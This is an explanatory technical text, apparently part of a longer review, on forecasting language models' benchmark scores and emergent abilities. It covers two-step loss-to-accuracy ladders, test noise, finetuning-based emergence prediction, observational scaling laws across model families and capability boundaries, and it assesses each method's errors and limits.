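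The printed constants for MMLU show how the chain works. For the smallest ladder run, the formulas give a loss of 1.43 and an accuracy of 27 percent. For the largest, they give 0.94 and 39 percent. For the 7-billion-parameter target, they give 0.75 and about 52 percent, but the model scored about 49 percent. Most of that gap comes from rounding in the printed constants, since the actual forecast was off by only 0.6 points.

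| Test | Error for the 7-billion model (points) | Error for the 13-billion model (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| HellaSwag (finishing a description) | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Social IQa (social situations) | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 10.4 | 11.1 |

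The average error was about 4 points. The forecast was too low on both ARC tests. On ARC-Challenge, it predicted about 51 percent for the 7-billion-parameter model, which scored nearly 62 percent.

An error in the predicted loss can grow or shrink when the second step converts loss to accuracy. For the larger target, the loss forecast was off by 18.5 percent on CommonsenseQA and 9.4 percent on ARC-Challenge, but the relative error in accuracy was 4.7 percent on CommonsenseQA and 17.5 percent on ARC-Challenge. Part of the reason is that the CommonsenseQA curve is less than half as steep as the ARC-Challenge curve, so the same error in loss changes accuracy less.

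Bhagia and colleagues also tried replacing the task loss with one that compares the right option with the wrong ones. This made the second step more accurate on average, as one would expect from Schaeffer and colleagues' argument, but the forecasts for MMLU got much worse, with errors of 9 and 10.4 points. The new loss varies within a very narrow range, so a small error in the first step causes a large error in the forecast score. On PIQA, which has two options per question, a loss of 0.69 corresponds to guessing and 0.65 to a score of 83 percent.

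A third option, the ordinary loss on a large sample of web text, cut the ARC-Challenge errors to 0.9 and 2.5 points. Its average error over the eight tests was also somewhat lower than that of the task loss. Bhagia and colleagues still recommend the task loss, because it did better on the two longest tests and should carry over more easily to unusual subjects. But they compared these options on the target models themselves, so a developer who had to choose beforehand might have chosen a less accurate one.

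The same ladder also gave forecasts for a model with 32 billion parameters, using 0.45 percent of that model's compute. The extrapolation factor was nearly 600. Errors were larger overall, but stayed within 3 points on HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa.

### Noise in the tests

Some of the difference between tests comes from how much their scores fluctuate. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) reports that the ARC-Challenge score of a 1-billion-parameter model ranged over 1.7 points during the last 30 checkpoints of training. No forecast can reliably be more accurate than the size of the fluctuations in the score it predicts.

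A test's noise here means the standard deviation of its score over the last checkpoints of a run, divided by the mean score. Its signal is the largest score gap between any two models of similar compute, also divided by the mean. Across 30 tests, the noise in a 13-billion-parameter model's scores explained about 43 percent of the variation in the error of two-step forecasts. The ratio of signal to noise was more useful for choosing between training datasets, where it explained about 63 percent of the variation in how often small models ranked 25 datasets in the same order as larger ones.

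Bhagia and colleagues reported a stronger link between noise and error. Across ten tests, the noise in their largest ladder model's task loss correlated at 0.82 with the error of the second step. But most of this correlation comes from one test, Winogrande, which was the noisiest and by far the worst predicted. Without it, the correlation in their published figures drops to about 0.33. Low noise is therefore weak evidence that a forecast is right, though high noise is still a reason to distrust one.

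Heineman and colleagues reduced the forecast error on 20 of the 30 tests by averaging the last few checkpoints of each small model. They also found that a selection of 16 MMLU subjects had a higher signal-to-noise ratio than all 57 together. Other researchers had found wrong answer keys in many of the noisiest subjects.

The largest gains came from measuring the loss on the right answer instead of the accuracy. This lowered the forecast error on 73 percent of the tests, including ARC-Challenge, where it fell from 9.7 to 2.1 percent. However, these are errors in predicting the loss. Forecasting accuracy still requires converting the loss to accuracy, which also depends on the wrong options.

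### Forecasting accuracy in one step

Krajewski and colleagues, whose programming forecasts came up earlier, argue that the intermediate loss does more harm than good because errors in the two steps compound. For multiple-choice tests, they adapt the power law from those forecasts by first removing the part of the score that guessing explains:

Q′ = (Q − Q₀)/(1 − Q₀)

Q is the measured accuracy, Q₀ is the accuracy expected from guessing, and Q′ is the accuracy rescaled so that guessing scores 0. If guessing scores 25 percent, a measured accuracy of 25 percent becomes a Q′ of 0, and 62.5 percent becomes 0.5. Q₀ was estimated by averaging the scores of ten tiny models. A power law in compute, with only two constants, was then fitted to −ln Q′.

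On an ordinary plot this law is an S-shaped curve, so it can describe a score that stays nearly flat and then rises. With a fixed 20 tokens per parameter and the same extrapolation factors as in the programming forecasts, the average errors were 0.7 points on ARC-Challenge, 1.5 on PIQA, 1.9 on ARC-Easy and 3.0 on HellaSwag.

In a comparison on the same models, the one-step law had an average relative error of 2.0 percent, compared with 6.4 and 6.7 percent for two versions of the two-step method. The size of this advantage is uncertain because the paper's breakdown by test gives the one-step law an average error of 4.7 percent.

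Bhagia and colleagues had come to the opposite conclusion. When they merged their two steps into a single formula, it did worse on four of the eight tests, and on CommonsenseQA the fitted curve did not depend on model size. But their merged formula had seven free constants fitted to only 16 finished models. Their target models were also trained on far more text per parameter than the ladder, and in that case compute alone doesn't determine the loss. Krajewski and colleagues offer a version with separate terms for parameters and tokens, which had an average error of 1.8 points on held-out runs.

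The simple law looks like the better choice for forecasting a few times beyond the largest small model, at least when every model has the same ratio of text to parameters. Neither study tests it at a factor of 100. As with the programming forecasts, the fit leaves out runs close to chance, so a developer cannot use it if all of its models are still at that level. Krajewski and colleagues found that extrapolation became reliable only above an amount of compute that varied by test.

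### The lettered format

Bhagia and colleagues mostly avoided this problem in the OLMo ladder through their choice of question format. They attached each option to the question separately, instead of showing the model a list of options, and counted the option with the lowest loss as the model's answer. Small models score above chance in this format and improve gradually.

In the more familiar format, the prompt lists the options and the model replies with a letter. Small models often guess. Bhagia and colleagues found that their ladder of small models gave no useful signal for this format, so they looked at checkpoints of the two target models. Accuracy began at chance, rose rapidly, and then improved slowly for the rest of training. The rapid rise came after about 70,000 training steps in the smaller target and 20,000 in the larger, and each model improved on every test at the same time.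 This shared timing suggests that the models were learning how to answer by letter, rather than learning the subject matter of all eight tests at once.

The rise came at roughly 1.2 × 10²² FLOP in one model and 1.3 × 10²² in the other, based on the reported step counts and batch sizes. Two models are too few to show that compute sets the threshold. The rise came at only six or seven times the compute of the largest ladder run, yet the ladder results showed no sign of it.

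Bhagia and colleagues forecast the final MMLU score in this format to within 0.4 points, but only by fitting the second step to checkpoints from after the rise. This required about half of the training run for the smaller target model and about a quarter for the larger. By then a developer has already seen the jump and is predicting only the final score.

### Loss thresholds

Pretraining loss might be a better scale than compute for locating a jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du and colleagues, 2024) found a loss threshold for MMLU. According to Schaeffer and colleagues' summary of the paper's claim, a forecaster can predict performance on a test from the loss, but only when the loss is below such a threshold.

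A threshold in loss has an advantage over a threshold in compute. A small model trained on a lot of text and a large model trained on less can reach the same loss with different amounts of compute. If performance depends on the loss, one threshold covers both models, and a developer can use an ordinary scaling law to work out when a planned model will cross it.

But the developer has to find the threshold first. Suppose three small models have losses of 2.9, 2.6 and 2.4, and all of them score 25 percent on a four-option test. The developer's scaling law correctly predicts that the target model will reach a loss of 2.1. The target will have the ability if the threshold is at 2.3, but not if it is at 1.9, and the small models' scores fit both possibilities equally well. The developer can estimate the sigmoid's floor from points on the flat stretch, but not L₀ or k. Measuring the loss more precisely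 doesn't help, because the developer still doesn't know how the test score depends on loss at values that no model has yet reached.

Once one model has crossed the loss threshold, the threshold can help forecast when later models will rise above chance. A developer catching up with a competitor could take it from the competitor's published results, but the developer of the most capable model would have to cross it to find it. Even a published threshold may not apply exactly in another laboratory, because loss depends on the text used to measure it and on how that text is divided into tokens.

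When Bhagia and colleagues plotted the OLMo models' accuracy in the lettered format against task loss, which is the loss on a test's answers, the curves for the two target models didn't coincide, and each needed its own fit. Two models from one family, with the same data, can therefore have equal task losses and different scores. This doesn't refute Du and colleagues, because task loss isn't the same as pretraining loss.

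### Grouping questions by difficulty

Wu and Lo (2025), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, look for signs of a coming jump while average performance is still flat. They propose that a flat average can hide two opposite trends. On hard questions, performance first gets worse with scale and later recovers, which gives a U-shaped curve. On easy questions, it improves, gets worse, and then improves again. The average barely changes while one group improves and the other gets worse, then jumps when performance on the easy questions starts to improve for the second time.

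An MMLU question about how heat "doesn't flow" according to the second law of thermodynamics illustrates the decline on hard questions. The right answer is from cold to hot without external energy. Smaller models gave this option the lowest average probability, 0.18, and gave 0.29 to the option that would be right without the "doesn't". A model that has learned the physics but overlooks the negation does worse than one that guesses, as with the reversals in hindsight neglect. For the easy questions, Wu and Lo point to double descent, a known pattern in which a network's test error falls, rises and falls again as the network grows.

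Slice-and-Sandwich, a method tested on 56 public models, forecasts accuracy past the jump from the results of models below it. A model's score on a question is the squared gap between 1 and the right option's share of the probability among the options, with the sign reversed so that higher is better. The method averages each question's score over all models below the jump, ranks the questions by difficulty using these averages, and splits them into three equal groups. It leaves out the middle group. It fits a fifth-degree polynomial in the logarithm of compute to the easy group's scores and a second-degree polynomial to the hard group's. It then extends both curves past the jump, averages them, and converts the result to accuracy with a straight line fitted to the smaller models.

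Wu and Lo tested the method mainly on MMLU, an arithmetic test and a test of questions in Persian. They fitted it only to models below about 3 × 10²², 6 × 10²² and 2 × 10²³ FLOP, respectively. On MMLU, the method predicted a steep rise, but a sigmoid fitted to the same models' accuracy did not. On arithmetic, the sigmoid also did reasonably well but missed the acceleration. Wu and Lo show these results in graphs and give no error figures, so it is hard to compare the method's accuracy with that of the OLMo ladder.

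A more basic weakness is that Wu and Lo located each jump by eye, using the larger models' scores, and then used it to decide which models to include. A developer whose models hadn't yet reached the jump wouldn't know where to make that cut. Wu and Lo also tried lower cutoffs, down to about 40 percent of the original compute. Most of the forecasts kept their shape, but the standard MMLU forecast failed when the cutoff moved from 3 × 10²² to 2 × 10²² FLOP.

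The choice of curve matters at least as much. The forecasts were poor with a seventh-degree polynomial for the easy questions, or with a fourth- or sixth-degree one for the hard questions. A third-degree curve for the easy questions worked on MMLU and arithmetic but was too flat on the Persian test. If performance on the hard questions is falling and the fall has begun to slow, the parabola fitted to it must eventually turn upwards, whether or not the models ever recover, so the method would have trouble telling a coming jump from a permanent plateau.

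The sorting may also exaggerate the pattern. Wu and Lo rank the questions using the same small models whose scores they then plot, which widens the gap between the easy and hard groups even where the differences are partly luck.

Not every test has these opposing trends. On a test of analogies, the easiest group hadn't turned upwards before the jump, and the forecast was somewhat too high. ARC, HellaSwag and a test of story understanding, which all improve steadily with scale, showed no U-shapes, which is consistent with the idea that the pattern accompanies a jump. The method also doesn't yet work for open answers. On a word-unscrambling task, Wu and Lo tried two finer measures of partial success, but neither tracked the share of exactly correct answers closely enough for them to convert a forecast back into a score.

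## Finetuning small models to bring the jump forward

Wu and Lo looked for signs of a jump in pretrained models without training them further. A developer can also train its small models a little further on the task, so that some of them score better than chance, and then use the results to estimate how good a model would have to be to do the task without that extra training. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) bases a forecast on this idea.

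They call the problem emergence prediction. The forecaster has only models that score at or near the floor when prompted with a few examples, and must predict when better models will start to score above it. The forecast gives little information about how high the score will eventually go.

Snell and colleagues measure a model's progress by its pretraining loss, L, because models of different sizes with the same loss had similar scores. They describe the score with a flat line that bends into a sloping one:

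score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

B is the floor, E is the loss at which the rise begins, and A is the slope after that. The sharp corner gives the threshold an exact position, though real curves may bend more gently. As with the loss thresholds discussed earlier, models that are all still at the floor provide almost no information about E.

### How finetuning moves the threshold

Finetuning means training an existing model further on a small, specialised set of examples. Finetuned models followed the same bent line, but the bend came at a higher loss, meaning in weaker models. More finetuning data moved the bend to an even higher loss. Finetuning shifted models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters by about the same amount if they had the same pretraining loss.

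Nobody has a full explanation for this. On MMLU, showing the model five examples in the prompt instead of none barely moved the threshold. Prefix tuning, which trains a short artificial prompt and leaves the model's parameters alone, also barely moved it. But LoRA, a form of finetuning that tightly restricts how the parameters can change, moved the threshold about as far as full finetuning, even in its most restricted version.

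So the parameters probably have to change, but a simple change is enough. This fits the idea that the model already partly has the ability and finetuning brings it out. Alternatively, finetuning may speed up a change that further pretraining would have produced. Snell and colleagues leave open which explanation is right.

### The emergence law

The emergence law relates the threshold to D, the number of finetuning examples:

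E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

C is the threshold at D = 1, where the logarithm is zero. The constants k and α determine how far the threshold moves as the data grow, and the shape of its curve. The table uses invented values (k = 0.01, α = 2, C = 1.80, natural logarithms).

| Finetuning examples | Loss at which the score starts to rise |
|---|---|
| 3,200 | 2.45 |
| 800 | 2.25 |
| 200 | 2.08 |
| 5 (stands for prompting alone) | 1.83 |

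A developer whose best small model has a loss of 2.0 could observe the first three thresholds and extrapolate to the fourth. The advantage is that the developer extrapolates over the amount of finetuning data, which is easy to vary, instead of over training compute.

The formula is undefined at D = 0, so Snell and colleagues represent the case of no finetuning by setting D to the number of examples in the prompt, which was five on MMLU. This choice is a convention, but moderately different values changed the forecasts only slightly.

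They put E(D) in place of E in the bent-line formula and fit all the constants at once to the scores of every finetuned model, rather than measuring each threshold separately. They give more weight to the smallest datasets. They also include the prompted scores, which are all near the floor and show only that the rise hasn't happened yet. An extra constant allows finetuned models to have a higher floor, since finetuning can teach a model which answers are common. On GSM8K, the school mathematics test, always giving the most common answer in the training set scores 2.6 percent.

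To get the uncertainty range, they draw 100,000 sets of constants, favouring those that fit the data well, compute a threshold from each, and take the middle 90 percent of the thresholds. The range's width depends partly on how strongly the procedure penalises a poor fit, which they had to adjust by hand because the sampling was otherwise unstable.

### Results on four tests

Snell and colleagues used models from OpenLLaMA, an open reproduction of Meta's LLaMA. They fitted the law only to checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter model, using six to nine per test. They held out the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models, which rose above the floor before their training ended. The settings they list add up to 78 finetuning runs for MMLU and 189 for CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatically acceptable.

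They counted a forecast as successful if it came within 0.1 nats of the actual threshold, which they found by fitting the bent line to the prompted scores of all three models. A nat is the unit of loss when the loss is calculated with natural logarithms.

| Test | Predicted threshold | 90% range | Actual threshold | Error | Largest successful extrapolation in compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.855 | 1.825 to 1.869 | 1.814 | 0.041 | 4.3 times |
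| GSM8K | 2.006 | 1.813 to 2.003 | 1.984 | 0.022 | 3.9 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.830 | 1.781 to 1.843 | 1.827 | 0.003 | 1.9 times |
| CoLA | 1.769 | 1.712 to 1.804 | 1.833 | 0.064 | 2.3 times |

All four forecasts succeeded by this standard, but 0.1 nats is a generous margin. It is the gap between Meta's 13-billion and 34-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 models, the larger of which took about 2.6 times as much compute to train. On CoLA, the ability appeared in weaker models than forecast, which is the more worrying direction for an error.

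The 90 percent ranges look too narrow. On MMLU and CoLA, the actual threshold fell outside the range, and it still did when Snell and colleagues estimated the range by refitting the law to resampled data. Four tests are too few to show how often such ranges fail, but two misses are enough reason to treat the ranges as rough.

To see how far ahead the method works, they removed the most advanced checkpoints one at a time and repeated the forecast. The last column of the table compares the training compute of the first model past the threshold with that of the most advanced model in the earliest successful forecast. On MMLU, the forecast worked with checkpoints trained with up to about 10²² FLOP, and the first model past the threshold was trained with about 5 × 10²² FLOP.

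The GSM8K figure is less secure. The forecast succeeded with two checkpoints removed, narrowly failed with three, and succeeded again with four. Snell and colleagues attribute the failure to noise and count the success with four removed. Stopping at the first failure would lower the factor from 3.9 to about 1.3. Also, three of the small checkpoints in the full fit were already slightly past the threshold, although they scored under 3 percent and a developer without larger models wouldn't have known.

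On CommonsenseQA, the forecast depended on the most advanced checkpoint. Without it, the forecast was off by 0.985 nats, nearly four times the gap in loss between the smallest and largest LLaMA 2 models. The uncertainty range did not reflect the size of this error, since 95 percent of the sampled thresholds were wrong by at least 0.858 nats.

The choice of finetuning examples mattered too. Snell and colleagues drew two random samples at each data size. On CommonsenseQA, the error was 0.035 using only one set of samples and 1.557 using only the other. A developer who drew only one sample at each size might get a good forecast or a useless one, and would have trouble telling which.

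### Comparing datasets and forecasting a harder test

In the first of two case studies, Snell and colleagues used the law to compare the pretraining datasets of two OpenLLaMA series, which differ mainly in their training text. They measured both series' loss on C4, a separate collection of web text, and correctly predicted that the second series would start to improve on MMLU at a higher loss than the first. The predicted losses were 2.254 for the first series and 2.311 for the second, and the actual losses were 2.226 and 2.318. They interpreted the second series' improvement at a higher loss as a sign that its training data was better.

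That conclusion needs more support. The two series also divide text into tokens differently, which can change the loss per token. And a model trained on text less like C4 might have a higher loss on C4 without being worse at MMLU. A developer choosing between datasets wants to know which one reaches the threshold with less compute, and comparing models by loss doesn't directly show that.

The second case study was a real forecast, with no larger model to check it against. It used APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. The LLaMA 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters solved 0.04, 0.04 and 0.16 percent of them. Finetuning moved the threshold here as well. The law predicted that the threshold without finetuning was about 0.15 nats beyond the largest model.

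Snell and colleagues converted this into a model size of about 325 billion parameters, with a range of roughly 250 to 500 billion, using a scaling law fitted to four LLaMA 2 losses read off a published graph. Resampling the data widened the range to 225–830 billion. Training a 325-billion-parameter model on the same text would take about 4.6 times the compute of the largest LLaMA 2 model, which is slightly further than any of the successful forecasts had reached.

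### How much notice a factor of four gives

How much time a factor of four in training compute represents depends on how fast developers scale up. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, reports in *Trends in AI* (2026) that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5 times a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. At that rate, a fourfold increase takes a little over 10 months. The 90 percent interval for the growth rate is 4 to 6 times a year, which gives a range of about 9 to 12 months.

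That is close to the best case. At a growth rate of 5 times a year, the CommonsenseQA factor of 1.9 gives about 5 months and the CoLA factor of 2.3 gives about 6. The stricter reading of the GSM8K result gives 2 months.

Better algorithms shorten the notice further, because the threshold is a level of loss and a more efficient training method reaches the same loss with less compute. Epoch AI estimates algorithmic progress at about 3 times a year, with wide uncertainty. If this multiplies the growth in compute, the combined rate is 15 times a year and a fourfold increase takes about 6 months. Growth in compute might slow after about 2027, as training runs approach the length beyond which extending them is no longer worthwhile. That would lengthen the notice.

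These figures are based on a smooth rise in scale, but a single developer tends to move in larger steps. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI historically increased training compute about 100-fold with each numbered generation of GPT, except GPT-5. A forecast that extends to four times the old model's compute doesn't cover most of a 100-fold step.

The developer could instead finetune checkpoints of the new model while it trains. A checkpoint taken a quarter of the way through the planned compute has used a fourth as much as the finished model will. In a nine-month run at a steady pace, the developer would then have less than seven months left to complete the finetuning experiments.

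### What the method assumes

The developer needs examples of the task. The smallest useful datasets often had a few hundred examples, taken from existing tests. MMLU has no training set, so Snell and colleagues finetuned models on its test questions and measured the score on a separate validation set. For a dangerous capability, someone would first have to write or collect hundreds of correct solutions, and finetuning on them might create the capability the developer is worried about.

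The method also assumes that a finetuned model and a prompted one rely on the same skill. A constant shift in the floor accounts for simple guessing habits, but not for a shortcut that works better in stronger models. The assumption is weakest for agents, which use tools to carry out long tasks, because they must combine many skills. Snell and colleagues warn that finetuning may help less for agents.

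Pretraining loss may not fully determine how a model responds to finetuning, either. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) reports that long pretraining can make a model less adaptable, especially when the new task differs from the pretraining text. The 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model was trained on over 300 tokens per parameter, far above the compute-optimal ratio of about 20. If its late checkpoints had become harder to finetune, the fitted law would be inaccurate. But the three model sizes responded similarly to finetuning at equal loss, which is some evidence against a large effect in this case.

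The most serious gap is that all four tests were known to be learnable. Snell and colleagues chose them because larger OpenLLaMA models had already risen above the floor. They didn't include a task that stays at the floor however large the model gets, so the results don't show whether the method would identify one. The law always returns some threshold, so it could indicate that performance will never rise above the floor only by returning a loss below what even a perfect predictor could reach.

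For some risks, the relevant threshold may be the finetuned one rather than the prompted one. If a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone with suitable data can finetune it, so the ability becomes available at the earlier threshold. The developer can measure that threshold directly, without extrapolating to the prompted case.

### Other ways to help a weak model

Berti and colleagues describe the fourfold range as the method's limitation. Results from van Adrichem and colleagues suggest that the limit is specific to this technique. They treat adding finetuning data as one of several ways to make a test gradually easier, and use hints instead.

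In their GSM8K forecast, described earlier, unaided scores began to rise at roughly 100 times the compute of the largest model in the fit. This isn't exactly comparable to the factor of four, because they judged the forecast by a larger model's score instead of by where the threshold fell.

Two simpler versions of their method need no second model. One puts the opening part of a worked solution in the prompt, and the other supplies the whole solution with random words hidden. Combining the two predicted the performance of the largest model in a family better than a standard curve did in 17 of 19 forecasts. In one forecast, a standard curve fitted to the two smallest models predicted a score near 100 percent on a mathematics competition for a model that scored 12 percent, while the forecast using hints was off by 3 points. But very weak models can't make much use of such hints. Models in the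 GSM8K family below 10²² FLOP solved at most 12 percent of the problems even when the prompt included the whole solution up to the final answer.

In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) run the weak model over an expert's solution instead of asking it for an answer. They record, for instance, how often the expert's next token is among the model's top few predictions. From early checkpoints, they extrapolated accuracy over an 18-fold range of compute with about half the error of existing methods.

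*Before They Can Solve* (Yu, Bukharin and colleagues, 2026) covers agentic programming tasks, where finetuning may work less well. Models that have only been pretrained score near zero on these benchmarks, partly because they can't operate the tools. Yu and colleagues take a successful attempt by a stronger agent, find the first step after which the program passes its tests, and let the weaker model continue from just before that step.

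For ten models, ranking by the share of tasks solved in at least one of 16 tries from that point gave almost the same order as ranking by score after agent training (a rank correlation of 0.988). HumanEval scores had a correlation of −0.394 with the scores after agent training. The 16-try measure helps a developer choose which model to train further, but it doesn't locate a threshold, and it requires an agent that can already do the task.

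## Forecasts from public models of many families

Forecasters can get more information from each small model through finetuning and hints, but they can also use more models. A family, a set of models built with the same recipe at different sizes, usually has only three to five models. But companies and universities have released hundreds of models, which anyone can test without paying to train them.

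Forecasting from many families is difficult because the same amount of training compute yields different scores in different families. Meta's Llama-2 7B took 8.4 × 10²² FLOP to train and scores 44 percent on MMLU. OPT-66B, an older Meta model, took nearly as much (7.1 × 10²² FLOP) but scores 27 percent, which is close to chance. Microsoft's Phi-1.5, which was trained on synthetic text, matches Llama-2 7B's score with about a seventieth of the compute. A plot of score against compute would show no trend across these three models.

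### One scale for many families

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, replace compute with a scale built from test scores. They collected the results of 77 pretrained models from 21 families on eight standard tests, including MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval. They applied principal component analysis, which finds a few weighted sums of the scores that capture most of the differences between models. The first component is roughly an average of all eight tests and accounts for nearly 80 percent of the variation. The second gives more weight to mathematics and code, and the third mostly reflects programming. Together, the three components account for about 97 percent of the variation.

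Their law has three parts:

B = γ · S

S = θ × log C + ν

score = σ(β · S + α)

B is a model's score on one of the standard tests, and S is that model's list of component values. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The constants θ and ν belong to one family and describe how efficiently that family turns compute, C, into capability. The constants β and α belong to the task being forecast and are the same for every family. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the sigmoid, which turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. The full version adds a constant that adjusts the sigmoid's range, but it made no difference in most of the fits.

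In an invented example of a fit with one component, family A gains 1 unit of capability with each tenfold increase in compute, and family B gains half a unit.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Capability, S | Score on the new task (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, small | 10²¹ | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| A, medium | 10²² | 2.0 | 27 |
| B, small | 10²² | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| B, medium | 10²³ | 1.5 | 7.6 |
| A, large | 10²³ | 3.0 | forecast: 88 |
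| B, large | 10²⁴ | 2.0 | forecast: 27 |

The four known scores show no clear trend with compute. At 10²² FLOP one model scores 27 percent and another 1.8, and the model with the most compute scores 7.6. The scores do fall on one curve when plotted against S. Undoing the sigmoid turns 1.8, 7.6 and 27 percent into −4, −2.5 and −1, which lie on a straight line with slope β = 3 and intercept α = −7. Family A's large model should reach S = 3, where the line gives 3 × 3 − 7 = 2, which the sigmoid converts to a predicted score of 88 percent.

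Ruan and colleagues also convert S back into compute, expressed as the amount a Llama-2 model would need to match a given model. In the example, if family A is the reference, B's medium model is equivalent to an A model trained with about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, although B's model used 10²³.

Within families, the first component rose nearly linearly with the logarithm of compute. In most families, compute explained over 90 percent of its variation. The fit was looser for the other two components.

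### Tests on supposedly emergent tasks

Ruan and colleagues tested the law on four BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent: three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, word unscrambling and questions in Persian. They fitted the law to weak models and checked it on strong ones. They usually set the cutoff at Llama-2 7B's training compute, which left 47 models for the fit and 30 for the test. The largest test model, Llama-3 70B, took 75 times as much compute to train.

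For the arithmetic tasks, this cutoff made the forecast trivial, because many of the weaker models already had nearly perfect scores. They lowered it to a quarter of its value, about 2 × 10²² FLOP, and removed GSM8K from the standard tests because its school mathematics problems include arithmetic. With these changes, the law still predicted the rise on all four tasks from models that mostly did badly. But like Wu and Lo, they chose their cutoff after seeing where the rise was.

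With three components, the new scale gave a much lower total squared error than compute or model size in seven of eight comparisons. Ruan and colleagues made these comparisons on each of the four tasks with two kinds of cutoff, one based on compute and one on accuracy. To avoid depending on a single cutoff, they moved it so that the held-out share of models fell from 60 percent to 5 percent, and added up the squared errors. Compute did reasonably well on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tasks, perhaps because averaging over many tasks removes some of the noise.

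"Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance" published its fitted formulas in May 2024 as predictions for models that didn't exist yet. By September, the formulas had been tested on 20 new models from eight families, including Llama 3.1 405B, and they predicted performance on the emergent tasks well. Predictions for GSM8K without step-by-step reasoning were somewhat off but followed the general trend. Testing on later models gives stronger evidence than a backtest.

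However, all of these forecasts start from the strong model's own scores on the standard tests. The researchers measured Llama 3.1 405B on MMLU and the other tests, calculated S, and used S to predict the model's subtraction score. A developer whose target model doesn't exist yet has no such scores, and must first extrapolate S from smaller models in the same family. The forecast then has two steps, with S in place of the loss, and the published errors cover only the second step. When Ruan and colleagues forecast directly from compute within one family, they typically needed at least five models. Even then, the Qwen1.5 and OPT families each gave an accurate forecast on one task and a poor one on another.

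### Why a jump can turn into a steep curve

Some of the rises in the fitted formulas are narrow. For three-digit subtraction, the number inside the sigmoid grows by 5.5 with each tenfold increase in Llama-2-equivalent compute. The score goes from 10 to 90 percent when that number grows by about 4.4, which takes only a sixfold increase in compute. Meta's 7- and 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 models differ by a factor of ten in compute. In a family with the same spacing, one model can be below the rise and the next above it.

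Pooling many families will probably put some models on the steep part of the rise, since each family has its own sizes and efficiency. The other three rises are much wider, at about 80-fold for the Persian questions, 95-fold for multiplication and 160-fold for word unscrambling. A family with a model at every tenfold step would have one or two points on each, but Wei and colleagues often had fewer models than that.

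A smooth curve fitted to pooled data doesn't prove that each family improves smoothly. If every family jumped straight from 0 to 100 percent, but at slightly different values of S, the pooled points would mix zeros and hundreds in the middle, and a sigmoid fitted to them would still rise smoothly. Intermediate scores from individual models are better evidence of gradual improvement than the shape of the fitted curve.

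### Agent benchmarks

Ruan and colleagues also tested their law on two agent benchmarks, AgentBench and AgentBoard, using instruction-tuned models. They held out the top 10 percent of models on each, which were GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench and only GPT-4 on AgentBoard. The law accurately predicted the held-out models' scores from models that scored over 10 points lower. Programming skill, measured by HumanEval, had the largest weight in the formula for each benchmark.

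OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their models' training compute, so the researchers had no compute-based forecast for comparison. The test also used very few models. When the researchers held out the top 20 percent of models on AgentBench instead, the forecasts followed the trend but were too low.

The success suggests that agents' performance in 2023 depended largely on skills that ordinary tests already measured. It doesn't mean that multi-step tasks are easy to forecast in general, because these agents used simple instructions and tools, and GPT-4 was a modest step beyond the models used in the fit.

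### What a compute budget can buy

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) again uses compute as the input, but predicts a capability boundary instead of the average score. The boundary is the score that 98 percent of models with a given pretraining compute fall below. Developers usually give a pretrained model further training, called post-training, and the results vary a lot even at equal compute. A developer can use the boundary to estimate roughly what score the best current post-training can reach with a given compute budget.

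The boundary is a sigmoid function of the logarithm of compute, with adjustable bottom and top levels. The fit penalises a prediction that is too low 49 times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount, which places the boundary near the top of the data. The data cover about 5,000 models from a public leaderboard and over 2,000 more that Zhang and colleagues tested themselves.

To measure the boundary's stability, the paper sorted the leaderboard models into four periods, the last ending in March 2025, then fitted the boundary on one period and checked it on the next.

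| Test | Estimated boundary at 10²⁴ FLOP (%) | Change between periods |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83 | some drift |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 70 | stable |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder MMLU) | 56 | stable |
| MATH Level 5 (competition mathematics) | 54 | clear drift upwards |
| MuSR (multi-step reasoning) | 54 | stable |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42 | stable |

"Stable" here means that the share of new models below the line stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98 percent. This is less strict than it sounds, because only 2 percent of models should be above the line. An error of 2 points could mean that none were, or that twice as many were as intended. The error averaged 2.2 points over the six tests, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignores compute. Accounting for compute therefore reduced the error, but by less than the smooth curves might suggest.

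The boundary drifted most for mathematics. Zhang and colleagues also fitted a boundary that depends on model size and release date. For models with 13 billion parameters, it rose from 3 to 94 percent on MATH Level 5 and from 15 to 52 percent on MMLU-Pro between 2022 and 2026, the span of their data. Some of this rise comes from training small models on more text, which adds compute without adding parameters. But the compute-based boundary for mathematics also moved, mainly at the high-compute end. A developer who relied on the old boundary would have badly underestimated what later models could do.

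These tests extrapolate in time but not in scale. Zhang and colleagues checked each boundary only at levels of compute that both periods shared, to avoid extrapolating in compute. So the stability results don't show that a boundary fitted below 10²³ FLOP would hold at 10²⁵. Zhang and colleagues also note that a new kind of training could raise the boundary at any level of compute, which would show up as too many models above the line in the next period. The test would therefore detect the change only after models with the new abilities exist.

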